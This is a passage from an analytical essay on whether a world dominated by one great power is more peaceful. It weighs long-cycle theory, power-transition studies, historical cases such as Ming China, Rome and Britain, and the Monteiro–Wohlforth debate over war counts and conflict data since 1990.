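| Britain | 1688–1714 | 1714–1740 | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 |

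Portugal is on this list despite its small population and army because Rasler and Thompson measure power at sea. For the period up to 1654, they count state-owned armed sailing ships that could cross an ocean. For later years they count ships of the line, battleships and naval spending, and after 1945 aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and nuclear warheads at sea. They class a state as a "global power" if it has at least 10 per cent of the total and operates beyond its own region, and as a "world power" if it has at least half.

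Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, used this approach to compare Modelski's theory with Waltz's from 1494 to 1983. A year counted as unipolar if one state had at least half of the naval capabilities, and near unipolar if the leader fell somewhat short of that. In the remaining years, power at sea was bipolar or multipolar. Thompson found the least warfare between global powers in unipolar and near-unipolar years, slightly more in bipolar years and much more in multipolar ones. When he examined shorter periods, however, bipolarity was sometimes as dangerous as multipolarity.

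Thompson's result is the best statistical evidence that unipolar systems are peaceful. His unipolar years included other global powers that could have fought the leader or one another, so the result is not true by definition.

But the leader's dominance may not have caused the peace. A global war destroys the loser's fleet and exhausts most of the participants, so the years afterwards are likely to be both unipolar at sea and free of large wars, even if naval dominance does nothing to prevent such wars. Rasler and Thompson's definition makes the cause harder to identify. They call a conflict a global war only if it leads to a new concentration of power, so some of the link between concentration and the timing of global wars is built into their theory. This objection applies less to Thompson's test because he measured warfare between global powers more generally, but the largest of those wars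 were global wars.

Thompson's unipolar years also differ from Monteiro's. Long-cycle theorists see Britain as the world power after 1815, while Monteiro classifies the system as multipolar because several European states had strong armies. Long-cycle theorists also date American leadership to 1945–1973, which Waltz considered the height of bipolarity. Thompson's result thus applies to periods when one state dominated at sea but others could match or surpass it on land. It also leaves out wars between the leader and weaker states, so it cannot refute Monteiro's argument.

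The theory claims to describe a regular pattern, but it is based on only five cycles. Its published schedule puts the next contest for leadership in 2030–2050, and all five global wars took place during that phase of the cycle. Rasler and Thompson describe the underlying process as a tendency and acknowledge that a leader could in principle keep its technological lead indefinitely.

### Why the results remain uncertain

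Geller and Singer (1998), in *War-prone systems*, acknowledged that research on whole systems had been less successful than research on pairs of states. They attributed many of the early difficulties to unclear concepts, especially confusion between the number of major states and the number of alliance blocs, but thought some consistent findings remained. Ray became more sceptical of the work using the index he had helped to design. Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, reviewed almost four decades of it and found inconsistent results, although a recent book had called concentration the most powerful predictor of conflict between states. They blamed the lack of a convincing theory of why concentration should cause or prevent war, not the index.

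These studies also have few independent cases. Measuring the distribution of power every five years from 1815 to 1965 gives about 30 observations, but the distribution in 1925 depended on the distribution in 1920. In effect, researchers are comparing a few long periods that differ in many ways. Bipolarity began at almost the same time as nuclear weapons and the United Nations, and the European empires broke up soon afterwards. With only one bipolar period, no statistical technique can reliably separate the effects of these changes.

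The measure of capabilities is also a problem in recent decades. The Correlates of War project's index gives so much weight to population, steel and energy that it put China ahead of the United States in 2007, with about 20 per cent of world capabilities against 14. Almost no one who studies polarity thought China was the stronger power then. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argue that such totals have had only mixed success in explaining history, and that using them to predict whether a state can impose its will is a category mistake, because power depends on the relationship between particular states and takes several forms that do not add up to one number. Forecasters still use these measures. IFs, a long-term forecasting model from the University of Denver, includes Ray and Singer's index in its estimates of how threats between states will change.

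The studies that start in 1816 contain hardly any information about a system with one great power. The Correlates of War project's list of major powers never falls below four, and it has had seven members since 1991, when Germany and Japan rejoined it after the Cold War. A researcher who only counted the powers on the list would conclude that the world became more multipolar at the time the United States lost its only equal.

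The leading state's share of the major powers' combined capabilities ranged from about 24 to 60 per cent between 1816 and 2007. Extending Mansfield's curve to a future unipole with 90 per cent, AI-enabled or otherwise, would be a guess. That share is far outside the observed range, and even in the most concentrated years, just after the Second World War, the Soviet Union was already a second great power.

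### Parity between pairs of states

Researchers who study pairs of states have far more cases. Organski's power transition theory predicts that war between two states is most likely when a challenger overtakes the leader. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this prediction on the strongest states from 1860 to 1975, using national output to measure power.

| Relationship between the two states | Cases | Cases with war |
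|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

All the wars came when one state was overtaking the other, but half of the overtakings did not lead to war, so overtaking looked necessary for war but not sufficient. Twenty cases are few for such a strong conclusion, particularly because one world war can appear as several warring pairs. Kim's study of earlier great-power wars also supports the emphasis on parity, but neither result explains why parity should matter.

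Later researchers extended the comparison to thousands of pairs of states, most of which included no great power. Many found that equally strong states had more conflicts. Gibler, in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, attributes this to how, when and where states formed. States tend to become independent in regional groups, so neighbours often start out with similar capabilities, and their relative strength then changes little. Newly independent neighbours may also have unsettled borders to fight over. Parity and conflict could therefore occur together without one causing the other.

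Gibler tested the link between power parity and the outbreak of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The link disappeared when he accounted for the conditions in which states had entered the system, whichever of several measures of those conditions he used. He also found no relationship between parity and wars in the same period.

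Gibler's result seriously weakens the general claim that equal strength causes conflict. It weakens Organski's original theory less, because that theory concerns the few most powerful states, whose relative strength does change. Germany, for example, overtook Britain in output before 1914 for reasons that had little to do with the age of their borders.

Size also complicates comparisons of relative strength. Large, powerful states get into more conflicts because they have more interests abroad and more means to pursue them. *Gravitating toward War* adapts a model from physics so that the risk of conflict rises with the size of two countries and falls with the distance between them. Unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict, but greater power in itself raises the risk. For example, one of two equal states might become four times as strong. If its greater power doubles the risk of conflict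 and the new inequality reduces it by 40 per cent, the overall risk rises by 20 per cent. A state that pulls ahead of its rival can therefore make conflict more likely even if inequality itself reduces the risk.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to militarised disputes, and argues that researchers have neglected the loss-of-strength gradient, the tendency of military power to weaken with distance. A country with ten units of strength at home may be able to use only five on another continent, which would put it at parity with a local state that has five. A study that compared their totals would instead record a two-to-one advantage. This problem is especially serious for unipolarity, because the unipole usually fights far from home.

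### From pairs of states to whole systems

Even a firm result about pairs of states would not show whether unipolar systems are peaceful. Ray, in *Does Democracy Cause Peace*, similarly warns that research on democracy often overlooks the problems of drawing conclusions about the whole system from pairs of states. Even if democracies rarely fight each other, for example, a world with more democracies could have more wars if it also had more pairs of a democracy and a dictatorship.

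The same problem arises with power. Suppose that two equal states have a 3 per cent chance of war with each other each year, and that two unequal states have a 1 per cent chance. In a system of five powers with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the dominant state forms four unequal pairs with the others, but those four form six equal pairs among themselves, so the expected number of wars is 0.22 a year. In a five-power system with shares of 40, 27, 17, 10 and 6 per cent, all ten pairs are unequal, and the expected number is 0.10. The system with a dominant state has a much higher concentration of power, 0.50 against 0.31, but more than twice as many expected wars.

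This calculation assumes that each pair decides on war without regard to anyone else. Wohlforth would object that a dominant state can protect the other four from one another, which would lower the risk in the six equal pairs. Monteiro would object that the risk in the four unequal pairs depends on whether the weaker state can find a sponsor. If either is right, the chance of war between two states depends on the system around them. An estimate from the Cold War, when many weak states had a superpower as a sponsor, may therefore not apply to a system with only one great power.

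## Earlier dominant powers in history

The statistics that begin in 1816 cover too few years of dominance by one state to support firm conclusions, so some scholars have studied older systems. Later writers called periods under Rome, imperial China and nineteenth-century Britain the Pax Romana, Pax Sinica and Pax Britannica, meaning the Roman, Chinese and British peace. These periods are useful evidence about the United States after 1990 only to the extent that its position resembles that of the earlier powers.

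### Whether the United States has a precedent

Monteiro thinks none of the earlier dominant powers led a unipolar system. He classes ancient Egypt and China, along with Rome and Persia, as empires rather than unipolar powers, and notes that France under both Louis XIV and Napoleon faced at least one other power of comparable reach. The same reasoning would exclude nineteenth-century Britain, since several continental states had much larger armies.

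In their edited volume *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) treated dominance as a matter of degree. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and asked how much of a system the strongest state controlled. If it dominated most of the system politically and militarily, they classed the system as mainly hierarchic, even if some neighbours remained independent. Rome meets this standard, although it never controlled the Parthian Empire to its east or the larger German tribes.

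By Monteiro's stricter definition, Rome was not a hegemon over the whole system. Its relations with its provinces cannot be evidence about unipolarity, but its relations with the neighbours it did not rule more closely resemble a unipole's relations with other states.

### How often balances failed to form

Waltz claimed that whenever one state had become dominant, others had restored a balance, "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Theorists had built this idea on modern European history, so Kaufman and his co-editors tested it elsewhere. Their eight case studies cover

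- Assyria and its neighbours, 900–600 BC
- the Greek cities and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome around 200 BC
- the Roman constitution and Roman expansion
- ancient India, about 600–232 BC
- ancient China up to its unification
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900.

In case after case, one state came to dominate. The editors also looked at whether other states had at least tried to stop it. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to restrain a state that might dominate the whole system. A king who joined that state against a local enemy was counted as siding with it, whatever his intention.

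Besides buck-passing, they suggested that resistance might fail because governments misjudge which rising power is the real danger and help one by blocking another. The rising power can also divide its opponents by offering some of them a share of the gains. A new balance is more likely when the system expands to include strong states from its edges, as happened in Europe with Russia and later the United States.

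The political scientist Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, judged that the evidence against the theory was mounting. He thought its stronger versions could not survive that evidence (*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Duck of Minerva, 2009).

This supports Wohlforth's claim that American dominance could last, but Kaufman and colleagues explicitly did not address whether balance or dominance brings peace. Several of the dominant states they describe gained their position by conquest. Qin, for example, unified China in 221 BC by destroying its six main rivals.

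### China and its neighbours, 1368–1841

The most detailed argument for peace under a dominant state concerns early modern East Asia. In *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his book *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang counts two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368, when the Ming dynasty came to power in China, and 1841, during the First Opium War with Britain. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and fought there until 1428. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Hideyoshi sent more than 160,000 troops to Korea, intending to conquer China next, and the Japanese withdrew in 1598 after Ming armies came to Korea's aid. Together these wars took up 29 of 474 calendar years, or about 6 per cent.

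These states could fight on a huge scale, so weakness does not explain the peace. Hideyoshi's war involved five to ten times the men and material of the Spanish Armada of 1588. Kang attributes the peace to the tribute system, under which China's neighbours formally accepted a lower rank and China largely left them to run their own affairs. He argues that China could credibly promise not to exploit states that accepted its authority. If he is right, China solved the commitment problem that, in Monteiro's theory, leads a unipole and a weak state to war.

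East Asian states competed with each other, and Japan tried to build its own tribute trade. But in *The Five-Hundred Years' Peace*, the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi found no tendency among these states to race for overseas empires or to arm against each other as European states did.

Vietnamese records give some support to Kang's account. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) uses data from a chronicle that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859. Vietnam was at war with another state in 27 of roughly 400 years. Most of the troop movements in the chronicle had nothing to do with the Chinese border. Vietnam's rulers worried more about rebellions and rivals at court, and about Champa and other kingdoms to the south and west.

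### The wars outside Kang's count

Kang's total depends on which peoples he counts as part of the system. According to Turchin's *Pax Sinica AD 1368–1841*, a largely favourable review of Kang's book, China had more than 250 conflicts on its northern and western frontiers during the same centuries. Some of the wars Kang leaves out were larger than many European wars of the time.

| Years | Opponents | Among Kang's two wars? |
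|---|---|---|
| 1407–1428 | China and Vietnam | Yes |
| 1449 | China and the Oirat Mongols, who captured the emperor | No |
| 1592–1598 | Japan against Korea and China | Yes |
| 1627 and 1636–1637 | Manchus and Korea | No |
| From 1644 | Manchus and Ming loyalists in China | No |
| 1750s | China and the Dzungars of Central Asia | No |
| 1765–1769 | China and Burma | No |
| 1788–1789 | China and Vietnam | No |

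Most of the excluded wars had at least one side from outside the four states. The Manchus, for instance, did not yet rule China when they invaded Korea. The war of 1788 is harder to leave out. The Qing dynasty, founded by the Manchus, sent an army into Vietnam to restore a king who had asked for help against rebels, and the rebels' leader defeated that army. Kang and colleagues expect a dominant state to intervene in this way and the weaker ruler to welcome it. But an invasion requested by one side in a civil war can still be a war, as the American campaign in Vietnam was.

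Kang acknowledges the frontier wars. In *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, an article for the Association for Asian Studies, he described two distinct patterns of relations in the region. Separating them is a reasonable way to study how the tribute system worked, but a poor way to measure how peaceful a dominant China was. The steppe peoples were a constant factor in Chinese strategy, so they belong to the system on the usual definition. Including them also makes China's dominance look less complete. Its enemies captured an emperor and foreign conquerors later took over the state, so China had serious military rivals for at least part of the period.

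The two patterns also make it doubtful that unequal power caused the peace. For much of the period, China was far stronger than Korea and stronger than most individual steppe groups, yet it had a long peace with Korea and frequent wars on the steppe. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, credit the peace to a hierarchy that the participants accepted because they shared a Confucian worldview, rather than simply to China's greater strength. If they are right, the case does not show that a dominant state brings peace to countries that reject its claim to lead.

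Other scholars doubt the cultural explanation. According to a review for the USC U.S.-China Institute, historians tend to treat the tribute system as a fiction, but Kang answers that all four states took part in it. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on ancient China in the 2007 volume, argues in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that Chinese dynasties learned restraint from their own wars. Campaigns against Vietnam or Korea could empty the treasury and drive peasants to revolt, so each dynasty eventually decided that peace was the better policy. In her account, the weaker states were safe partly because they were hard to conquer.

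A count of wars between states also leaves out violence within them. Fettweis's *Early Modern War Dataset* lists Japan's civil wars as a single conflict lasting from 1500, when the dataset begins, to 1589.

### Peace for Rome and for Britain

Historians usually date the Pax Romana from 27 BC to AD 180. People in the interior provinces, such as southern Spain or western Asia Minor, lived for generations without seeing an invading army. During this period Rome also conquered most of Britain and Dacia (now largely Romania), fought the German tribes and repeatedly went to war with Parthia. The peace of the interior depended on taxes and soldiers from conquered peoples, and those who resisted could suffer heavy losses. The Jews of Judaea rebelled in 66 and again in 132. The Roman historian Cassius Dio put the number of Jewish fighters killed in the second revolt at 580,000, a figure many historians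 doubt.

Annexation also changes how statistics classify later violence. Once Rome had annexed a kingdom, fighting between the two sides would count as a rebellion instead of a war between states. An empire can therefore reduce the number of interstate wars by abolishing states, even if just as many people die.

The peace associated with British dominance from 1815 to 1914 was mostly limited to Europe. No war in those years drew in all the great powers, but Britain fought Russia in the Crimea, and Prussia defeated Austria and then France while Britain stayed out. With its small army, Britain could have done little to stop Prussia. Outside Europe, British forces fought in Afghanistan, Burma, China, India, Sudan and southern Africa, often to gain territory or open markets.

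Counts of wars between states leave out many of these colonial wars. The *HCD codebook*, which accompanies data on wars from 1816 to 1945, has a separate category, "extrasystemic", for a state's war against a non-state group outside its territory. The Correlates of War project makes a similar distinction and does not list Britain's 1879 war against the Zulu kingdom as interstate. The Zulus had a king, a territory and an army that destroyed a British column at Isandlwana, but European governments did not recognise their kingdom as a member of the international system.

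People near the centre of Roman and British power had more peace than those at the edges, whom Rome and Britain often attacked. This resembles what Monteiro expects of a unipole, though neither power was one by his definition.

### Systems with three great powers

Researchers can also use ancient history to study what happens when no state dominates. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, studied systems with exactly three great powers. He counted only "central wars", meaning intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. He left out smaller wars because the ancient record of them is too patchy to compare.

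| System | Great powers | Period | Central wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 281–202 BC | 4 | 20 years |
| China, Three Kingdoms | Wei, Wu, Shu | AD 214–264 | 3 | 17 years |
| China, late Northern and Southern Dynasties | Eastern Wei, Western Wei, Liang and their successors | AD 535–577 | 2 | 22 years |

There were nine central wars in 174 years of tripolarity, or one every 19 years. Motin compares this with one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 in multipolar ones. He argues that if two of the three powers combine, the third has no one left to ally with, so each has to treat any friendship between the others as a threat to its existence. When one power starts to collapse, each of the other two also rushes to seize its land before the other can. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars.

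The comparison depends partly on the dataset. With a larger one that Motin also cites, the average interval becomes 31 years for bipolar systems and 85 for multipolar ones. Systems with three powers still do worst, but multipolar systems now look much safer than bipolar ones, rather than slightly safer.

Motin chose three cases that had the same number of great powers but differed in almost everything else, so that this number would be the most likely cause of whatever else they had in common. But all three systems also grew out of the break-up of a larger state, and their rulers wanted to reunite it. The Hellenistic kings hoped to restore Alexander's empire, and the Chinese emperors each claimed to be the rightful ruler of all China. Rulers with such aims would probably have fought often whether there were three of them or five.

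He excludes unipolar systems because they cannot have a war between great powers. His study is therefore relevant mainly to what might follow American dominance. He believes that China, Russia and the United States already form a three-power system.

### A ranking with unipolarity in the middle

Ofer Israeli's *International Relations Theory of War* (2019) covers 1816 to 2016 and ranks unipolar systems as more stable than multipolar ones but less stable than bipolar ones. He defines stability by the number, frequency, length and death toll of the wars that great powers take part in. He measures a state's power by its territory as well as its economy and armed forces.

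Israeli explains the ranking with two opposing pressures. Anarchy pushes great powers to expand, while the risk of losing what they have pushes them to keep the system as it is. He argues that caution prevails when there are two great powers and expansion when there are three or more, and that the pressures are about equal when there is only one. But he offers no independent way to measure these pressures, so the theory could be made to fit a different ranking just as easily.

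The evidence for the middle position is also limited. Israeli dates the bipolar system to 1946–1991, which puts the Gulf War in the bipolar period and leaves only 25 years of unipolarity by 2016, all under American dominance.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Writers gave periods such as the Pax Romana their names because they seemed peaceful. A researcher who studies dominance through those periods has picked cases that already fit the conclusion that dominance brings peace. If twenty states had dominated their regions and only four had kept the peace, a researcher who studied only those four would find peace under dominance every time.

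The starting date can have the same effect. If Kang had begun in 1271, when the Mongol ruler Kublai Khan proclaimed the Yuan dynasty in China, he would have had to count two invasions of Japan and two of Vietnam in under twenty years. Kang has a reason to begin later, since the tribute system he is explaining took shape by the fourteenth century. But the Yuan was also a dominant power in East Asia, so a test of whether dominance brings peace has to include it.

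Researchers also need periods without a dominant power for comparison. Kang and colleagues concede that their Vietnamese data cannot show whether hierarchy caused peace, because China and Vietnam were in a hierarchic relationship throughout. Motin avoids part of the problem by selecting systems by their number of great powers before counting their wars, and Thompson does the same with naval power.

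Even this approach can favour dominant states, because it counts the wars that create them against the multipolar systems they replace. Napoleon and Hitler tried to dominate Europe and failed, and their wars count against multipolarity. Qin succeeded in conquering its rivals, but its wars of conquest also count against the earlier multipolar system, since the record of Chinese unity begins only after the last rival surrendered.

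## Counting wars since 1990

Wars since 1990 are better documented than those of Rome or Ming China. Scholars have agreed lists of the recent wars and yearly estimates of deaths, but they still disagree about whether the period was peaceful. Monteiro used these lists to argue that unipolarity is more prone to conflict than bipolarity or multipolarity. Wohlforth answered that the period was the most peaceful on record.

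### Monteiro's comparison

Monteiro took his wars from the Correlates of War project and sorted them by the system in which they occurred.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Interstate wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
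| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The 13 American war years are 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and every year from 2001 to 2011, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and, for most of that time, in Iraq. Monteiro calculated that the unipolar period made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war. He found this puzzling, because the United States is a democracy and many scholars think democracies settle disputes more easily and fight shorter wars.

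### Great-power years and calendar years

The last row of the table divides wars by great-power years. Monteiro counts each of the 33 multipolar wars once, however many great powers joined it. The First World War adds one war to the total, although all eight of his multipolar great powers fought in it. If each great power's entry into the two world wars counted separately, the total would rise from 33 to 46 and the multipolar rate from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent, which is still about a third of the unipolar rate.

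Dividing by calendar years makes a much bigger difference.

| System | Wars | Calendar years | Wars per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 33 | 130 | 0.25 |
| Bipolar | 3 | 44 | 0.07 |
| Unipolar | 4 | 22 | 0.18 |

Unipolarity now falls in the middle. The multipolar system had about six great powers at a time. Each was partly responsible for one war every 24 years on average, so a new war began about every four years. The United States, the only great power under unipolarity, entered a war every five and a half years. That is far more often than the average great power in the multipolar system, but less often than new wars began in that system as a whole.

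Wars per great-power year are the right measure for Monteiro's theory because it is about what a state does when no equal can stop it. Wars per calendar year better measure how peaceful the system is, since the people living in it care how often great powers go to war, not how many great powers share the responsibility.

Four wars are enough for only a rough test of the two comparisons. The test assumes that wars break out independently and at a constant rate. At the multipolar rate per calendar year, there would be an average of 5.6 wars in 22 years, and four or fewer about one time in three, so the lower unipolar figure could easily be luck. At the multipolar rate for a single great power, there would be an average of only 0.9 wars in 22 years, and the chance of four or more would be between 1 and 2 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation for the higher unipolar figure.

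But the average great power before 1945 is a strange standard for the United States, which was already far from average during the Cold War. It fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, or 13 of the 44 bipolar years. Its share of years at war rose from about 30 per cent in that period to 59 per cent after it. Monteiro's bipolar figure of 16 per cent is lower because it includes the Soviet Union, which he counts as hardly ever at war.

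### Afghanistan and Iraq

Most of the 13 war years come from the long campaigns against insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. An interstate war needs a recognised state on each side. Sarkees notes in *The COW Typology of War* that a conflict can move from one class of war to another when the combatants change. The Correlates of War project counts the interstate war in Afghanistan as ending in December 2001, after the Taliban government fell, and the one in Iraq as ending in May 2003. It lists the fighting that followed as separate wars between a state and non-state forces abroad.

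With those dates, the United States was in an interstate war in 1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003. That is 4 of 22 years, or 18 per cent, the same as the multipolar figure. Even this count favours Monteiro's argument, because it treats a war of a few weeks as a full year of war. The four invasions and air campaigns lasted about eight months in all.

Monteiro kept Afghanistan on his list to 2011 and Iraq to 2010. The interstate file in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) stops in 2007, so he had to add the last four years himself. Keeping both wars on the list that long would be reasonable if he had treated the other periods the same way, but it seems he didn't. The 14 bipolar war years match Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, so they don't include the Soviet Union's long war against Afghan insurgents. Adding 1980 to 1989 would raise the bipolar share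 from 16 to 27 per cent. The multipolar share would rise too, probably by a lot, since Britain and France spent much of the nineteenth century fighting colonial wars that the interstate list omits.

Leaving out the insurgencies is absurd in its own way, because it implies that the American war in Iraq ended in six weeks. It also excludes nearly all the casualties, as Wohlforth himself pointed out. A measure of how much fighting a unipole gets into should include the insurgencies. A comparison with other great powers should also include similar wars in the figures for 1816 to 1989, which nobody in this exchange did.

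The choice matters even more over a longer period. If the system was still unipolar in 2025, the interstate phases give 4 war years out of 36, or 11 per cent. Counting Afghanistan until the American withdrawal in 2021 gives 23 out of 36, or 64 per cent. (Both figures assume that the short American campaigns in Yemen and Iran in 2024 and 2025 killed too few combatants to qualify as wars.)

### Wohlforth's reply

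Wohlforth called Monteiro's two measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" By all the other measures he listed, he considered the unipolar period the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century. He added that conflict researchers nearly all agreed on this but disagreed about the causes.

He relied in part on the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. In a newspaper article that year, Pinker and the political scientist Joshua Goldstein put the rate of death in war at close to 300 per 100,000 people in the Second World War, nearly 30 in the Korean War and the low teens during the Vietnam War. It fell to single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and to less than 1 in the early twenty-first century.

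A decline this large is real, but its exact size is less certain than it looks. Our World in Data's *Deaths in ongoing conflicts (best estimate)* (2026) takes its figures before 1989 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and its later ones from Uppsala, and the two may count deaths slightly differently. The source changes in the same year that Monteiro uses to separate bipolarity from unipolarity, so part of any change at that point could come from the difference in method.

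Both institutions also count only people who die in the fighting, not those who die of hunger or disease because of it. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo caused 5.4 million extra deaths between 1998 and 2007. Other researchers think the true number is much lower, but even a fraction of that estimate would exceed all the battle deaths Uppsala recorded in many of those years.

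Monteiro anticipated this reply in a footnote. He accepted that wars since the Cold War may have been less deadly, but doubted that anyone could measure how much polarity contributed. He suggested that any decline was partly because the United States chose to build a military that relies on expensive equipment to keep casualties down. A unipole that fought in the same places with cheaper weapons and more soldiers might cause more deaths.

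### The record up to 2025

Wohlforth wrote in October 2012, near the end of a relatively peaceful period. Uppsala reported at the time that it had found no conflicts between states from 2004 to 2007. But PRIO found that every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War.

Uppsala adds together three kinds of organised violence: conflicts in which at least one side is a state, conflicts between non-state groups, and attacks on civilians. Together these killed almost 75,600 people in 2019, according to *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020). That was the lowest total since the Syrian civil war began in 2011, but deaths rose steeply afterwards.

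| Year | Deaths in organised violence | Conflicts involving a state |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 120,000 (later revised upward) | 54 |
| 2022 | 237,000 (later 310,000) | 55 |
| 2023 | 154,000 | 59 |
| 2024 | 187,000 | 61 |
| 2025 | 244,600 | 65 |

The revisions to recent death counts are large. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg 2023) reported 237,000 deaths for 2022. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues 2024) raised that figure to 310,000, an increase almost as large as the total for 2019. Recent figures are therefore provisional, and the one for 2025 may well rise.

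Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts in 2025, the most in any year since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen of them killed enough people to count as wars, the most since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, also a record. However, in a total like this, a border clash with 25 deaths counts the same as the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people during the year. The total also rises when one country has several conflicts at once. The 65 took place in only 35 countries, and Myanmar alone had five.

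The deaths were concentrated in a few places. About 153,000 people died in conflicts involving a state, 62 per cent of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 died in attacks on civilians, many of them in massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. PRIO's announcement describes all 245,000 deaths as battle-related, but nearly a third were deliberate killings of civilians by armed groups or governments.

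Deaths in organised violence rose from about 1 per 100,000 people worldwide in 2019 to about 3 in 2025. Battle deaths alone were close to 2 per 100,000. This is worse than the period Wohlforth was describing but still far below the levels of the Korean and Vietnam wars. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) reports more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before them. So Wohlforth's claim describes the first two decades of unipolarity well, apart from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, but has become much weaker since.

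*Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett 2026) names the eight interstate conflicts of 2025. They fit into Monteiro's ranks as follows.

| Belligerents | Interstate conflicts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Great power and minor power | United States (with Britain) and Yemen |
| Major power and major power | India and Pakistan |
| Major power and minor power | Russia and Ukraine; Israel and Iran; Israel and Syria; Israel and Yemen; Pakistan and Afghanistan |
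| Minor power and minor power | Thailand and Cambodia |

The United States is a main party to only one of the eight conflicts, although the list has no separate entry for its bombing of Iran in June 2025. Two count as interstate only because Uppsala treats the Houthi movement, which holds Yemen's capital, as the country's government. In five of the eight, a nuclear-armed state other than the United States fought a state without nuclear weapons. Wohlforth said in 1999 that his argument applied less well to such conflicts. Monteiro expected them in a unipolar system too, but his theory mainly concerns the unipole's own wars, which do not account for the recent increase.

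Whether these figures count against unipolarity depends on whether the system is still unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth said in 2023 that it was. If they are right, the years with the fewest and the most interstate conflicts since 1946 both fall within the unipolar period, so unipolarity alone can't explain either. A scholar who thinks unipolarity ended some years ago can instead attribute the increase to its end.

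The Uppsala researchers lean towards that second reading. In their article, which Bartlett quotes, they argue that the United States is turning against the order it built, and that the record for 2025 supports those who see the end of the Pax Americana. But when Bartlett asked about the Trump administration, one of the researchers, Therése Pettersson, replied that the data could not establish a causal link with American policy and that the rise in interstate conflict began before the current administration. Her caution is right, because the same data would also fit if American influence declined because conflicts multiplied, or if the two had little to do with each other.

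### American interventions

Lists of wars leave out most of what the American military does abroad, such as air strikes, rescues and shows of force. The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University tries to count all of it. In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2023), the political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half came after 1950, and more than a quarter after the Cold War.

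These fractions imply about one intervention a year before 1950, a little over two a year during the Cold War and more than three a year from 1990 to 2019. Kushi and Toft also concluded that after the Cold War the United States relied more on force and less on threats, even though it had less at stake. One would expect this if the Soviet Union had been restraining the United States.

The project's totals include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, though, so sending warships to a foreign coast can add as much to the total as the invasion of Iraq. Newspapers and official documents also record small operations in the 1990s much more fully than those of the 1820s, which would make the number rise even if American behaviour had stayed the same. Whether several operations in one region count as one intervention or many is also partly subjective.

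Even with a perfect count, it would be hard to isolate the effect of polarity, because a country intervenes more as its reach grows, however many equals it has. The United States had a small navy and no overseas bases in 1820, but had bases on several continents by 2000. Comparing the Cold War with the years after it is fairer, since American forces could reach almost anywhere in both periods. The increase between those two periods is about half.

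### Whether the long peace could be luck

The largest wars kill so many people that the timing of one or two of them determines whether an era looks peaceful. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, studied this problem in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003.

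He found that the size of wars follows a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare, but much less rare than everyday experience with quantities such as height suggests. Hardly anyone is twice as tall as the average person. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power of 0.53. A war is therefore about 30 per cent as likely to pass a threshold ten times as high, and about 9 per cent as likely to pass one a hundred times as high.

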